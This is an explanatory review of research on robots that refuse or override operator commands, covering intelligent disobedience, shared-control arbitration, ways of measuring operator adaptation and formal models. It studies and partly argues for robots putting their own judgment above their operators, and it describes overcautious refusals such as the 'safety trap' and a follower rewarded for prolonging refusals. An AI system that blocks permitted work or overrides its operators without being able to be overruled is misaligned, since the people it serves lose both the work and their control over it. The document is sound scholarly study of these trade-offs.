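# How human operators adapt to robots that may refuse or deviate from their commands

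## Robots that refuse or deviate, and what operators can do about it

Some robots do not always carry out their operators' commands. A robot may stop, steer another way or answer no, usually because its sensors or program indicate that the command would cause harm or an error. The operator, who gives commands by joystick, hand movement, speech or text, then has to decide what to do.

An operator driving a wheeled inspection robot from a control room may not see a low pipe on the floor just below the camera's view. When the operator pushes the joystick forward, the robot's range sensor detects the pipe and the robot halts, although the way ahead looks clear on the screen. The operator pushes again and the robot stays still. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses a similar case, in which a remotely driven robot detects an obstacle its operator does not know about, to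 argue that robots need to be able to question or override commands. But the halt helps only if the operator reacts well, for example by looking for another camera angle, which will reveal the pipe. An operator who instead decides that the sensor is faulty and turns it off will drive into the pipe.

### Refusal, override and their lookalikes

A deviation occurs when a robot registers the operator's command but, by design, does something else. It is a refusal if the robot does not carry out the command, as at the pipe. It is an override if the robot alters the command or carries out a different action, such as slowing down or steering around the pipe while the operator holds the stick straight ahead. Researchers use these terms more loosely. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) describe a guide dog as "overriding" an instruction when it will not step into the road,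 although the dog takes no other action instead.

A malfunction, a delay or a misunderstanding can look like deliberate deviation to an operator in the control room. A motor may have seized, a slow radio link may have held up the command, or the robot may have mistaken "left" for "lift". Mirsky's example of "perceived" disobedience is a factory arm that stops its routine because of a faulty motor. *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) likewise separates intentional disobedience from the kind that arises when a robot misreads a command or receives an incomplete one. An operator who can tell these cases apart knows whether to wait out a delay, reword a command, call a technician or, after a refusal, check what the robot detected.

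Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that it is easy to build a machine that does not comply, since it only has to ignore its user. They count non-compliance as deliberate only if the machine can execute users' commands and reasons about a command instead of reacting to it directly. Two of their ten examples are borderline cases in which a household robot declines to fetch a sandwich, once because its battery is empty and once because there is no food in the house. They list both as refusals but concede that the machine has no real choice, which puts these cases closer to malfunction than to the halt at the pipe.

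### Intelligent disobedience

The best-known kind of deviation is called intelligent disobedience, a term from guide-dog training. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, a page by the American guide-dog school The Seeing Eye, uses the term for a dog's refusal to obey a command that would put its handler in danger. At a street crossing, the handler listens to the traffic and gives the command "forward" when it is moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn right on red or run the light, and if one is coming, it disobeys until the way is safe. Trainers also teach the dogs to ignore a command that would take the handler off the edge of a subway platform.

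Intelligent disobedience works because the dog has information that the handler lacks. Hornig and Mirsky base their general account on this asymmetry, in which the assistant can tell whether a proposed action is harmful and the person proposing it cannot. In robots, intelligent disobedience means deviating from a command in a way that serves the operator's own goal or safety, even if there is no danger. Mirsky and Stone describe an intelligent cane that directs its user to another route because the chosen one is blocked, and a semi-autonomous wheelchair that brakes on a congested road while its driver keeps pressing the accelerator. *Intelligent Disobedience* (Somasundaram, Kiselev and Loutfi, 2023) proposed the idea for remotely driven robots, and *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Mayol-Cuevas, 2022) argued for something similar in handheld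 robots.

Many refusals fall outside the term. In one case from Slavkovik and colleagues, a patient asks a nurse robot for water, but the robot goes to another patient who shows signs of cardiac arrest. In another, a cleaning robot leaves a spill on the floor because the schedule assigns that floor to a different robot. Both robots may be right, but neither serves the person who gave the command. An operator may well react differently to such a refusal than to one meant for the operator's own benefit.

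Mirsky and Stone split intelligent disobedience into five steps. The robot holds a standing objective, such as keeping its handler safe. It interprets the handler's present command, infers the plan behind it, and checks that plan against both the command's purpose and the standing objective. If it finds a conflict, it mediates by, for example, proposing an alternative, asking a question or overriding the command. Inferring the plan lets the robot object early. In Mirsky's example, a guide robot could safely take the next turn its handler asks for, but the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot safely navigate, so the robot immediately proposes a different route. The five steps do not cover how the operator reacts. Mirsky and Stone acknowledge that their framework has almost nothing corresponding to the post-rebellion stage in Coman and Aha's older framework for "AI rebel agents".

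How far a robot can deviate depends on how much it is allowed to do by itself. Mirsky describes this with a six-level scale modelled on the levels of vehicle automation.

| Level | What the system does by itself | Robot example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | Runs a fixed routine | None: the factory arm with the faulty motor only appears to disobey |
| L1, support | Supports actions that the person performs | A robot interrupts its human teammate to ask what an ambiguous instruction means |
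| L2, occasional autonomy | Handles well-defined sub-tasks | A robotic vacuum refuses to go on cleaning because a small animal is in its path |
| L3, limited autonomy | Has full autonomy in some conditions and may hand control to a person | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| L4, full autonomy under constraints | Works continuously, though people can override it | A warehouse robot breaks out of its fenced area to remove explosives from a fire |
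| L5, full autonomy | Works in all conditions without oversight | None: the example is a farm-management program that abandons its original mission |

The same level can include both refusals and overrides. At L2, Mirsky places both the vacuum cleaner, which refuses, and a wheelchair that overrides its user by blending their instructions with its own navigation goals. Guide dogs are at L2 when they refuse to cross and at L3 when they pull the handler round an obstacle. Mirsky places most existing cases at these two levels, with remotely operated robots at L2 and vehicles that override their drivers at L3, and considers disobedience at L4 and above rare in current systems.

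### How much of the command gets through

The wheelchair is an example of shared control, an arrangement in which the operator's input and the robot's own plan jointly determine the movement. The rule that decides how much weight each side gets goes by the name of arbitration. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, give the common form:

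output = *a* × robot command + (1 − *a*) × operator command

The weight *a* runs from 0, where the operator drives alone, to 1, where the robot does. (The convention varies. In some papers the weight belongs to the operator's command, so that 1 means full human control.)

In this example, +1 is full speed forward, −1 is full speed backward, and *a*, the weight given to the robot's command, is 0.7. The robot plans to go forward at full speed, and the operator pulls the stick all the way back. The output is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4, so the robot still moves forward at 40 per cent of full speed. To stop the robot, the operator would need an input *x* that satisfies 0.7 + 0.3*x* = 0. That input is −2.33, but the joystick only goes to −1. If the operator lets go, the input is 0 and the robot moves forward at 70 per cent of full speed.

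If a robot commands +1 and its command has weight *a* in the blend, the operator can stop it with an input of −*a*/(1 − *a*), which is within the joystick's range only if *a* is 0.5 or less. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a joypad-driven robot that weights the operator and the obstacle avoidance equally, so a full pull on the stick cancels a full command from the robot. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps the robot's weight at 0.8 so that the human always keeps some control, but at that cap the robot still moves forward at 0.6 even when the operator pulls fully back. The weight depends on the robot's confidence in its guess about what the user wants, so pulling back may lower the weight. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) raises the operator's share whenever the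 two commands differ widely, so that the operator can break away. Collier and colleagues blend only the direction of movement and leave the speed to the joystick, so their arm stops when the user lets go.

In the formula, a refusal corresponds to *a* = 1 with a robot command of 0. If the commands were instead blended at equal weights, a robot whose safety module commands a stop while the operator commands full speed would still move at half speed. For this reason, some systems do not blend commands. They pass the operator's commands through unchanged until one would lead to an unsafe state, and then replace that command.

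Other systems use the operator's command only to infer which of several known goals the person has in mind, and then choose the movement themselves. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) compare using such a system to driving a car and controlling its speed only through cruise control. They also show mathematically that no operator input can produce some movements. An operator who changes goals midway must push towards the new goal with effort proportional to that already spent on the old one before the robot detects the change.

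### What the operator can do

Operator adaptation is a change in how operators give commands, made in response to a robot's deviations or to a warning about them.

The operator can comply by accepting the halt and choosing another route. The operator can also rephrase by giving a new command for the same end, using different words with a robot that takes speech or a different angle with a joystick. Rephrasing makes sense if the robot misunderstood, but it may be useless if the robot refused, since the pipe is still there.

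The operator can also oppose the robot by giving input against its movement, like the full pull on the stick in the example above. According to *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021), users whose intentions conflict with the assistance "fight" it, and their workload goes up. Whether they can override the robot depends on the weight of the robot's input.

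Probing means giving commands to find out when the robot will deviate. For example, an operator might back up and approach the same spot slowly, then fast, then from the left. Aronson and Short report from their earlier research that users explore assistance in this way, reason about how it behaves, and change their inputs to get the result they want. Changing inputs in this way can become exploiting, which is using the robot's behaviour for a purpose its designers did not plan. Users in that research found by intuition that they could park the robot between its known goals by keeping its estimate of their intention balanced. An operator at the pipe might exploit the halt by driving at full speed and relying on the sensor to brake. This is not necessarily harmful, but it turns a backup safety function into the normal way of stopping.

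An operator can stop competing with the robot for control in two ways. The first is to let the robot find its own way past the obstacle, which people do in the system with the 0.8 cap by giving no input. The second is to switch off the robot, or just the function that caused the deviation.

Different operator responses to a robot's refusal or deviation often look the same to an observer. An operator who pushes the joystick a second time may be opposing the robot, testing how it reacts, or trying again because they believe the first push did not register.

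### When the robot can communicate

Much of the operator's guesswork comes from not being told when or why the robot will deviate. The robot, or the people who deploy it, can give the operator notice that it may deviate or is about to, and an explanation of the reason. The message "stopping" is notice, and "stopping: pipe ahead, 20 centimetres high" contains both.

Either can come at several moments. Before the drive, an instructor or a start-up message can tell the operator that the robot halts for obstacles the camera may miss. This takes no time during the drive, but the operator still won't know which command will fail. Just before the deviation, a tone or a line on the screen can identify the command, provided the sensor detects the pipe early enough for the operator to react. During the deviation, the robot can report why it is standing still. Afterwards, it can explain what happened,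 which is too late for this pipe but may help with the next one. If the robot never communicates, the operator can judge only from its movement.

Slavkovik and colleagues want the machine to justify every refusal with grounds that fit the case. It would give a safety analysis when the issue is danger, and a record of what it attempted when the task turned out to be impossible. But more explanation is not always better. Mirsky cites a study by Vered and colleagues in which operators performed better, and trusted the system more, when they could request information as needed than when it came in a fixed sequence.

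A robot's design limits what operators can be told in advance about its refusals. Slavkovik and colleagues describe machines that refuse everything on a fixed list, machines that run a series of checks once some threshold is crossed, and machines that learn from experience which commands to check. A manual can include the fixed list, but a notice about a machine that keeps learning may be out of date within months.

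### The costs of obedience and of deviation

A robot that always obeys carries out its operator's mistakes. This is a particular risk for remote operators, who rely on a camera picture when the robot may have better sensors for the task. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine that does everything it is asked is of limited use and may be unsafe, and Mirsky adds that strict obedience limits what the machine can contribute to a team. These arguments come from position papers and are strongest where the robot has better information than the operator.

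The objections to deviation concern its effect on the operator. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, warns that too little autonomy leaves the user with a high workload, while too much erodes the sense of control. Collier and colleagues measured this erosion. They had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can, with the weight given to the robot's command set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Afterwards they measured people's sense of agency, the feeling of causing the robot's actions, with questions such as whether the arm had moved as if it obeyed their will. As the robot's weight rose, the sense of agency fell and the arm's path got shorter. Across trials, a higher sense of agency went with a longer path (a correlation of 0.52). The robot's command always pointed straight at the can that people were trying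 to reach, so bad assistance cannot explain the loss. Most of the participants were young, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying the result directly to disabled people who depend on such an arm. Advocates of deviation still have to account for the result, because it suggests that a robot can weaken its operator's sense of agency even when its actions are correct.

Deviations can also make a robot harder to trust and predict. Mirsky acknowledges that they may erode trust when they contradict human intuition, even if the outcome is good, and that they make it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. Hornig and Mirsky describe a "safety trap," in which the system keeps preventing harm indefinitely and the person never reaches the goal. The robot may refuse because its information is wrong. At the pipe, for example, a dirty sensor could make it refuse to cross an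 empty floor.

In that last case the operator needs a way to insist, but it is not obvious when the robot should yield. Slavkovik and colleagues would let users overrule a refusal that protects only themselves, or one that rests on law or ethics, if they have the authority and accept liability. If the refusal protects the robot, they would allow an override only in an emergency, and if it protects bystanders, they would never allow one. But elsewhere in the paper they write that the operator should have no choice when obeying would seriously harm the user, as with a robot guide dog at a crossing. As stated, this conflicts with letting users overrule a refusal that protects only themselves. Whether users should be able to insist may depend on how much they can check. A surgeon who insists on a risky approach can weigh the robot's reason for refusing, but a blind pedestrian cannot see the car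 that makes crossing dangerous.

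## How changes in operator behaviour are measured

Researchers detect operator adaptation by recording many commands and comparing them over time, between people, or between drives with and without robot deviations. They also ask the operators questions. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), for example, 25 people operated a robot with a joystick while software recorded the robot's state, every joystick input and the robot's running estimate of the person's intent. The participants filled in a questionnaire after each condition and compared the interfaces at the end.

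### Logs

A log is a time-stamped record of what the operator commanded and what the robot did. Most measures computed from it can also change for reasons unrelated to adaptation.

| Measure | What researchers count | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | Seconds from start to finish | A slow network link, or time the robot spends stuck |
| Collisions | Contacts with obstacles | Better obstacle avoidance by the robot alone |
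| Corrective movements | Small reversals soon after a command | An unsteady hand or a jerky robot |
| Opposing input | Share of the time in which the operator commands against the robot's movement | How often the robot deviates |
| Repeated or rephrased commands | The same command again, or new words for the same goal | Poor speech recognition |
| Takeovers | Switches to manual control | How easily the operator can reach the switch |

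A program needs an exact definition of opposing input to count it, and one option is to use the angle between two directions. *A Reactive performance-based Shared Control Framework for Assistive Robotic Manipulators* (2023) defines disagreement as the normalised angle between the person's command and the resulting movement. Collier and colleagues propose a similar angle for monitoring part of the sense of agency during a task. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports how much the human and robot agree.

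In shared control, this angle depends on the arbitration weight as well as on the operator. Suppose the operator steers due left while the robot plans to go straight ahead, both at full speed. With equal weights, the robot moves diagonally, 45 degrees away from the operator's command. If the robot's weight rises to 0.7, the angle grows to about 67 degrees, even though the operator's command hasn't changed. Researchers who compare two weights can avoid this problem by measuring the angle between the operator's command and the robot's own command, which is 90 degrees in both cases.

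Counts of conflicting commands have a similar weakness. Hall (2019) studied a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels that lets a remote person move around a building and talk to people there. Hall counts a conflict whenever obstacle avoidance makes the robot execute something other than the driver's command. This count does not distinguish a driver who steers at a wall by mistake from one who keeps steering at it on purpose. The total number of commands also depends on the hardware, because drivers had to tap a button for every command rather than hold it down.

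The amount of input is also ambiguous, because less input may mean less work, less influence or both. *CoNav Chair* (2025), an evaluation of a shared-control wheelchair, treats more frequent joystick input as a greater burden on the user. But in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), people generally used the joystick less when the robot had more autonomy, and they also felt less in control.

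### Questionnaires

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA-TLX, which asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Some combine the six ratings into one score, which can hide changes in individual ratings. If notifying operators of a refusal lowers frustration by 12 points but raises mental demand by 12, the average stays the same. The ratings also don't identify a cause, since an operator may be frustrated by the robot's refusals or by lagging video.

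Trust questionnaires are also limited, because they can hardly register an increase in trust once ratings are near the top of the scale. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, had 20 people drive a simulated rescue robot that could switch between manual and autonomous driving. In one group of ten, only the operator could switch modes, while in the other the robot could too. After each of five trials, the operators rated statements such as "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time" from 1 to 5. In the group whose robot could switch modes, mean trust rose from 4.6 to 4.9, just below the maximum.

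The same questionnaire asked operators whether they had accurately perceived the robot's intentions. This measures whether people believe they understand the robot, and someone with the wrong idea of it could still answer 5. Asking operators to predict the robot's next move would be a better test. Still, in the group whose robot could switch, operators who reported better mutual understanding initiated fewer switches (a correlation of −0.66) and finished sooner (−0.72). The group had only ten people, and there is no way to tell which came first, so this is weak evidence that understanding reduces takeovers.

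Some trust ratings come from people who never operate the robot. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), for example, 54 people rated robots' responses to unsafe commands in short written scenarios. Such ratings can't show whether the same people would comply with a refusal or switch the robot off.

Questions about sense of agency measure a person's considered judgement of who caused the movement. Psychologists also measure the feeling of having caused it, using an indirect method called intentional binding. They ask people to estimate the delay between their input and the movement, and people tend to underestimate the delay when they caused the movement. Both methods require the operator to answer questions, whereas software can compute a disagreement angle continuously while the operator works.

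### Interviews

Researchers use interviews to learn what operators believed about the robot and why they acted as they did. They usually transcribe the recordings and attach short labels, called codes, to passages. An operator's remark that the sensor was probably dirty might get the code "suspected fault", and a remark that pushing was pointless might get "gave up". The researchers define each code in a codebook, revise the definitions as they read more interviews, and group related codes into themes, such as "beliefs about why the robot stopped".

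Two people may code the same transcript differently. To check for this, a second coder labels some of the passages without seeing the labels from the first. The percentage on which they agree is misleading, because some agreement will occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Anna and Ben both check the same 100 passages for the code "suspected fault". They both apply it to 20 passages and both leave it off 65. Anna alone applies it to 10 and Ben alone to 5, so they agree on 85 per cent. Anna has used the code on 30 per cent of the passages and Ben on 25 per cent. If they had applied it at random at those rates, they would be expected to agree on 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the passages. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. Researchers often treat values above 0.6 as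 good agreement, though there is no firm cut-off. Anna and Ben would then discuss the 15 passages they coded differently and tighten the definition.

A high kappa means the coders interpreted the operators' words in the same way, but the operators may still have been wrong about what they did. People forget, work out reasons afterwards, or give the answer they think the interviewer wants. An operator who fought the robot for two minutes may remember only a brief struggle. Researchers can reduce these errors by playing back the drive during the interview and comparing the operator's account with the log.

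In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked people who had supervised a simulated robot to explain when and why they stepped in. These explanations may not always match what people did. One novice said of a robot that had stopped moving, "I could have intervened quicker", yet novices as a group stepped in earlier than anyone else. This person may have been an exception, but checking that would require their individual log. The paper sorts people's reasons under three headings (the robot's behaviour, timing and the surroundings) but reports no coding procedure or check on agreement between coders.

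### Why opposing input falls

An operator who opposes the robot for 20 per cent of one drive and 10 per cent of the next may have come to understand why the robot deviates. The same fall would appear in the log if the operator had become resigned after learning that pushing back achieves nothing, or had come to rely on the robot too much and accepted every halt without checking it.

Opposing input, the share of a drive during which the operator opposes the robot, may also fall because the robot deviated less. Suppose the robot deviates for 40 per cent of the first drive and the operator opposes it for half of that time. Opposing input is then 20 per cent. If the robot deviates for only 20 per cent of the next drive and the operator again opposes it for half of that time, opposing input falls to 10 per cent, even though the operator is just as likely to resist a deviation as before. Researchers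 can detect this by dividing the time the operator spent opposing the robot by the time the robot spent deviating, instead of by the length of the whole drive.

The researchers can help distinguish between the remaining explanations by deliberately making the robot halt in front of an empty floor and watching what the operator does. Operators who understand the robot will probably check the camera, find nothing and insist on going ahead. Those who rely on it too much will take a detour, and those who are resigned may do the same. The researchers can then interview operators who took the detour to find out whether they believed there was an obstacle or had given up trying to overrule the robot.

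### Separating notice from practice

Operators also improve with practice, so a study of notice needs a comparison. Suppose two groups drive the same course twice. Before the second drive, the researchers tell one group that the robot halts for obstacles below the camera's view, and they tell the other group nothing. Opposing input falls from 20 to 10 per cent of trial time in the group with notice, and from 20 to 14 per cent in the group without it. The effect of notice is the difference between the two falls:

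(20 − 10) − (20 − 14) = 4 percentage points

The group without notice is the control group. Its opposing input fell by 6 percentage points between the drives because of practice and anything else that changed, such as fatigue or resignation. Without this group, the researchers would credit notice with the full 10-point drop in the group that received it. Notice accounts for only 4 of those points, or 24 seconds of opposing input in a ten-minute trial.

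The subtraction assumes that both groups would have changed equally if neither had been given notice. Researchers assign people to groups at random to make this likely, but small groups can still differ by chance. If the change in opposing input has a standard deviation of 10 points across people, a study needs about 100 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4-point effect. Experiments with robot operators often have 20 to 60 people in total.

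Researchers need fewer people if everyone drives both with and without notice, because they can compare each person's two drives. But the order of the drives affects the results, because people have had practice by the second one. In the following table, notice again lowers opposing input by 4 points, and practice lowers it by 6 points on the second drive.

| Order | First drive | Second drive | Apparent effect of notice |
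|---|---|---|---|
| Without notice, then with it | 20% | 10% | 10 points lower |
| With notice, then without it | 16% | 14% | 2 points higher |

Using only one order gives the wrong answer. If half the operators drive in each order, the average is (10 − 2) / 2 = 4 points, which is correct. Researchers call this counterbalancing. It works for a warning tone, which researchers can switch off between drives. It works less well for an explanation, which operators can't deliberately forget, so separate groups are safer.

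Counterbalancing also fails if people learn more in one order than in the other. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023) describes an earlier shared-control experiment in which this happened. People who began with complex driving tasks showed no further learning on simple ones, while those who began with simple tasks were still learning when they reached the complex ones.

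A single short session can't show that adaptation lasts. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin analysed learning in the rescue-robot experiment, in which operators trained for 20 to 25 minutes, passed a driving test and then completed the same course five times. The operators' performance had still not levelled off after about 75 minutes. In the example above, the group without notice might also reach 10 per cent after a few more drives, which would mean notice only sped up learning. Or the group with notice might return to 20 per cent a week later. To find out, researchers would have to bring both groups back, preferably to an unfamiliar course and without repeating the notice.

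### Locus of control

Operators' personalities may also affect these measures. In telepresence driving, the trait researchers have examined most closely is locus of control. People with an internal locus of control think events depend mainly on their own actions, while people with an external one attribute more to luck or other people. A robot that changes its driver's commands might bother people with an internal locus more.

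Takayama, Marder-Eppstein and colleagues (2011), in *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System*, had 24 people, none of them roboticists, steer a telepresence robot through an obstacle course from their own homes or offices. Each person drove once with assistance and once without, in counterbalanced order. When a command would have caused a collision, the assistance searched for a similar safe command, and if it found none, the robot did not move. The experimenters told the participants that the robot would slow down or stop for obstacles, so the study can't show what difference telling them this makes.

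With assistance, the average number of collisions fell from 3.46 to 1.08, but the average time rose from 135 to 199 seconds. Some of the extra time came from stalls. If a driver could not free the robot within 30 seconds, an experimenter moved it by hand. Even after subtracting 30 seconds for each stall, the assisted runs were 38 seconds slower.

Takayama and colleagues then split the drivers at the median score for locus of control. The more internal half took 210 seconds on average, and the more external half took 131. Acharya, Kunde and colleagues (*Inference of User Qualities in Shared Control*, 2018) and Hall both write that the internal drivers "fought against the autonomy". But Takayama and colleagues did not measure whether drivers' input opposed the autonomy, and the averages include the unassisted runs, which had no autonomy to oppose. The internal drivers may instead have been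 slower because they drove more carefully.

The statistics are also weaker than they look. The test for locus of control has 41 residual degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations left for estimating chance variation). With only 24 people in the sample, the analysis must have treated each person's two runs as if they came from different people. Takayama and colleagues also report that assistance no longer had a significant effect once they included personal traits, and conclude that traits can outweigh assistance. This is hard to explain, because each driver had the same personality in both runs, so personality alone can't account for the difference between the runs.

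Operators' traits also influenced their questionnaire answers. None of the six NASA-TLX ratings differed significantly between assisted and unassisted driving, but people who played more video games rated the task as less physically demanding (2.17 against 3.83 on a seven-point scale). If one group in an experiment happened to contain more gamers, it might report a lower workload regardless of the robot's behaviour.

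Acharya and colleagues followed up with a telepresence experiment that did record conflicting commands. Thirty people drove a robot with two forms of obstacle avoidance, a restrictive one meant to keep the robot well away from obstacles and a permissive one that let the driver get closer. Highly internal drivers had the largest share of conflicts under both forms, and the researchers suggested that these drivers might want more control and grow frustrated with the robot. Hall then reported results from another 30 people who followed the same procedure. The table shows average conflicts as a percentage of average commands in Hall's data.

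| Locus of control | First 30, restrictive | First 30, permissive | Second 30, restrictive | Second 30, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly internal | 43% | 35% | 35% | 22% |
| Average | 39% | 25% | 37% | 32% |
| Highly external | 33% | 30% | 49% | 34% |

The highly internal drivers had the largest share of conflicts in the first group and the smallest in the second. Each driver in the second group received 20 dollars instead of 10, but the small number of drivers is a more likely reason for the reversal. Only 6 of the 60 drivers were highly external, and individuals varied widely. In the first group, highly internal drivers averaged 189 conflicts under the permissive form, with a standard deviation of 221. Hall concludes that researchers should be careful about drawing conclusions from small user studies.

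In the rescue-robot experiment, Chiou and colleagues found no link between locus of control and either completion time or the number of takeovers. Operators with a more internal locus of control trusted the robot less, but only among the ten whose robot could not switch modes by itself. None of the 20 operators had a highly external locus of control, so the experiment could not compare the two extremes. There is little reason to think that locus of control reliably predicts how much an operator will oppose a robot.

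### Expertise

There is better evidence that experience affects interventions, although it comes from a robot that got stuck rather than refusing a command. Jiang and colleagues recruited 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators. Each watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel maps and could intervene once per map by giving it a point to drive to. Until they intervened, everyone watched the same recorded run, so differences in the robot's behaviour could not have caused differences in when people intervened.

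Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. More experienced operators gave the robot time to recover. To see whether the interventions had helped, Jiang and colleagues continued the simulation from each one and measured how much ground the robot covered. The robot covered more ground after interventions by intermediate and experienced operators, but novices' interventions were not significantly better than leaving it alone. On one map, the robot did better by itself than with human help.

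Confidence ratings predicted these results poorly. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators (6.8) and well above the intermediate group (4.2), although only 19 of the 27 people gave ratings. The timing analysis has the same flaw as the assisted-driving study, because it treats the 108 interventions by 27 people as independent. The size of the difference is also uncertain because only five of the operators were experienced.

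The finding still matters for studies of notice. If most of the experienced operators were in the group given notice, that group would probably wait longer before intervening, and the researchers might wrongly attribute the longer wait to the notice.

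## Formal models of the operator's response

Researchers need a model of the operator to predict how the operator will react to a robot's next deviation, or to build a robot that allows for that reaction. Such a model gives the probability of each command in each situation. The proposed models differ mainly in whether the operator's commands depend on what the robot did before.

### Orders that contain mistakes

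*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) calculates what an operator loses if a robot always obeys. In the model, the operator knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot has to infer the operator's preferences from the orders. The robot has no extra information about hazards, but it can combine many orders so that occasional mistakes average out. If the operator has steered it around puddles nineteen times, the robot may treat an order to drive through one as a mistake.

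The operator is "noisily rational", which means that better orders are more likely but not certain:

probability of an order ∝ exp(value of the order / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β makes the orders more random. Suppose there are two orders, one worth 1 to the operator and the other worth 0. With β = 1 the operator gives the better order 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 2 only 62 per cent. A robot that always obeys therefore earns 0.73 or 0.62 on average, while a robot that knew the operator's preferences would earn 1. Milli and colleagues call the extra reward the autonomy advantage, which here can reach 0.27 when β = 1 and 0.38 when β = 2.

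The best possible robot with a correct model of the operator provably never does worse on average than an obedient robot, since it can always choose to obey. It can outperform the obedient robot only by disobeying, and the two do equally well only if the operator makes no mistakes. In simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were the best choice anyway. The robot's long-run advantage is larger when the operator is error-prone, although it also learns more slowly from that operator's orders.

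The guarantee fails if the robot's model leaves out something the operator cares about. For example, an operator might order the robot through a puddle because someone on the far side needs help, which a robot whose model has no term for urgency would misread. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with a correct model, but still did better than the obedient robot.

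Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features. If a robot estimates preferences from a single order by choosing those that make the order most probable, it should nearly always agree with that order. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its own estimate would have led to the same choice. Low agreement suggests that features are missing, so the robot goes on obeying.

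The operator in Milli and colleagues' model never adapts to the robot. Each order depends on the situation and the operator's preferences, not on whether the robot obeyed the last one. If a real operator exaggerated commands after a refusal, the robot would mistake the exaggeration for evidence of the operator's preferences. Milli and colleagues tested the model only on simulated operators.

### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

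In Hornig and Mirsky's game, the operator has less information than the robot. The operator, called the leader, proposes an action, and the robot, called the follower, obeys or disobeys. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes again. Every action reaches the goal, causes harm or does neither. The follower can tell all three kinds apart, but the leader can tell only whether an action reaches the goal.

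The leader scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower scores +1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one, and gets nothing for reaching the goal. In a one-step game, the follower's best strategy is to block harmful actions and obey all others. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that if a safe path to the goal exists, the leader can propose any action that might lead there, rely on the follower to block the harmful ones, and arrive in a finite number of steps. If no safe path exists, the leader stays unharmed but never reaches the goal, an outcome called the safety trap.

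The scoring gives the follower an incentive to prolong the game. It earns a point every time it blocks a harmful proposal, and later points count as much as early ones, so it scores more if the leader stays in a trap forever than if they finish the task. Hornig and Mirsky answer that a leader who can reach the goal in one action can keep proposing that action, and the follower will lose a point for each refusal. This argument is less convincing further from the goal, because the follower could lose one point by blocking a harmless step and earn far more if the leader then wandered into a trap.

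The follower earns those points only if the leader keeps proposing harmful actions, and a leader who remembers refusals has little reason to. If the follower blocks only harmful actions and the surroundings never change, the leader can tell from a single refusal that an action is harmful. Suppose the operator at the pipe can go ahead, left or right, and only the way ahead is harmful. An operator who remembers refusals will be refused at most once there, while one who chooses at random each time has a one in nine chance of being refused twice in a row.

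Real operators can't draw this conclusion as safely. A car that blocked a crossing may have left, or the sensor may have been wrong, so trying again can be sensible. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that their model doesn't cover changing surroundings or faulty followers. They offer the game as a basis for user studies but report none.

### Switching after a disagreement

Operators may also give up their own plan because the robot resists it. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) modeled this in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model*. The operator and the robot follow different strategies for the task. After each disagreement, the operator switches to the robot's strategy with probability α, the operator's "adaptability". The memory is "bounded" because the operator reacts only to the last few steps, on the assumption that people lack the time and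 mental capacity to weigh the whole history.

For a simplified case, suppose α is 0.3, the robot persists, and nobody switches back. After one disagreement, 30 per cent of operators have switched. After two, 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent, have switched, and after three, 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. This assumes that all operators are equally adaptable. If 30 per cent of them always switched and the other 70 per cent never did, the figure would be 30 per cent after the first disagreement and would not rise after that.

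A robot can estimate an operator's adaptability, α, during a task. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) lets α take five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all five start out equally likely, the average estimate is 0.5. When the operator clearly insists once, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales the results to sum to 1, which lowers the average to 0.25. A second insistence lowers it to about 0.17. In practice the robot learns more slowly, because the operator's goal may be unclear. The robot's goal may also be unclear to the operator, since an arm moving straight ahead could be going to either of two bottles.

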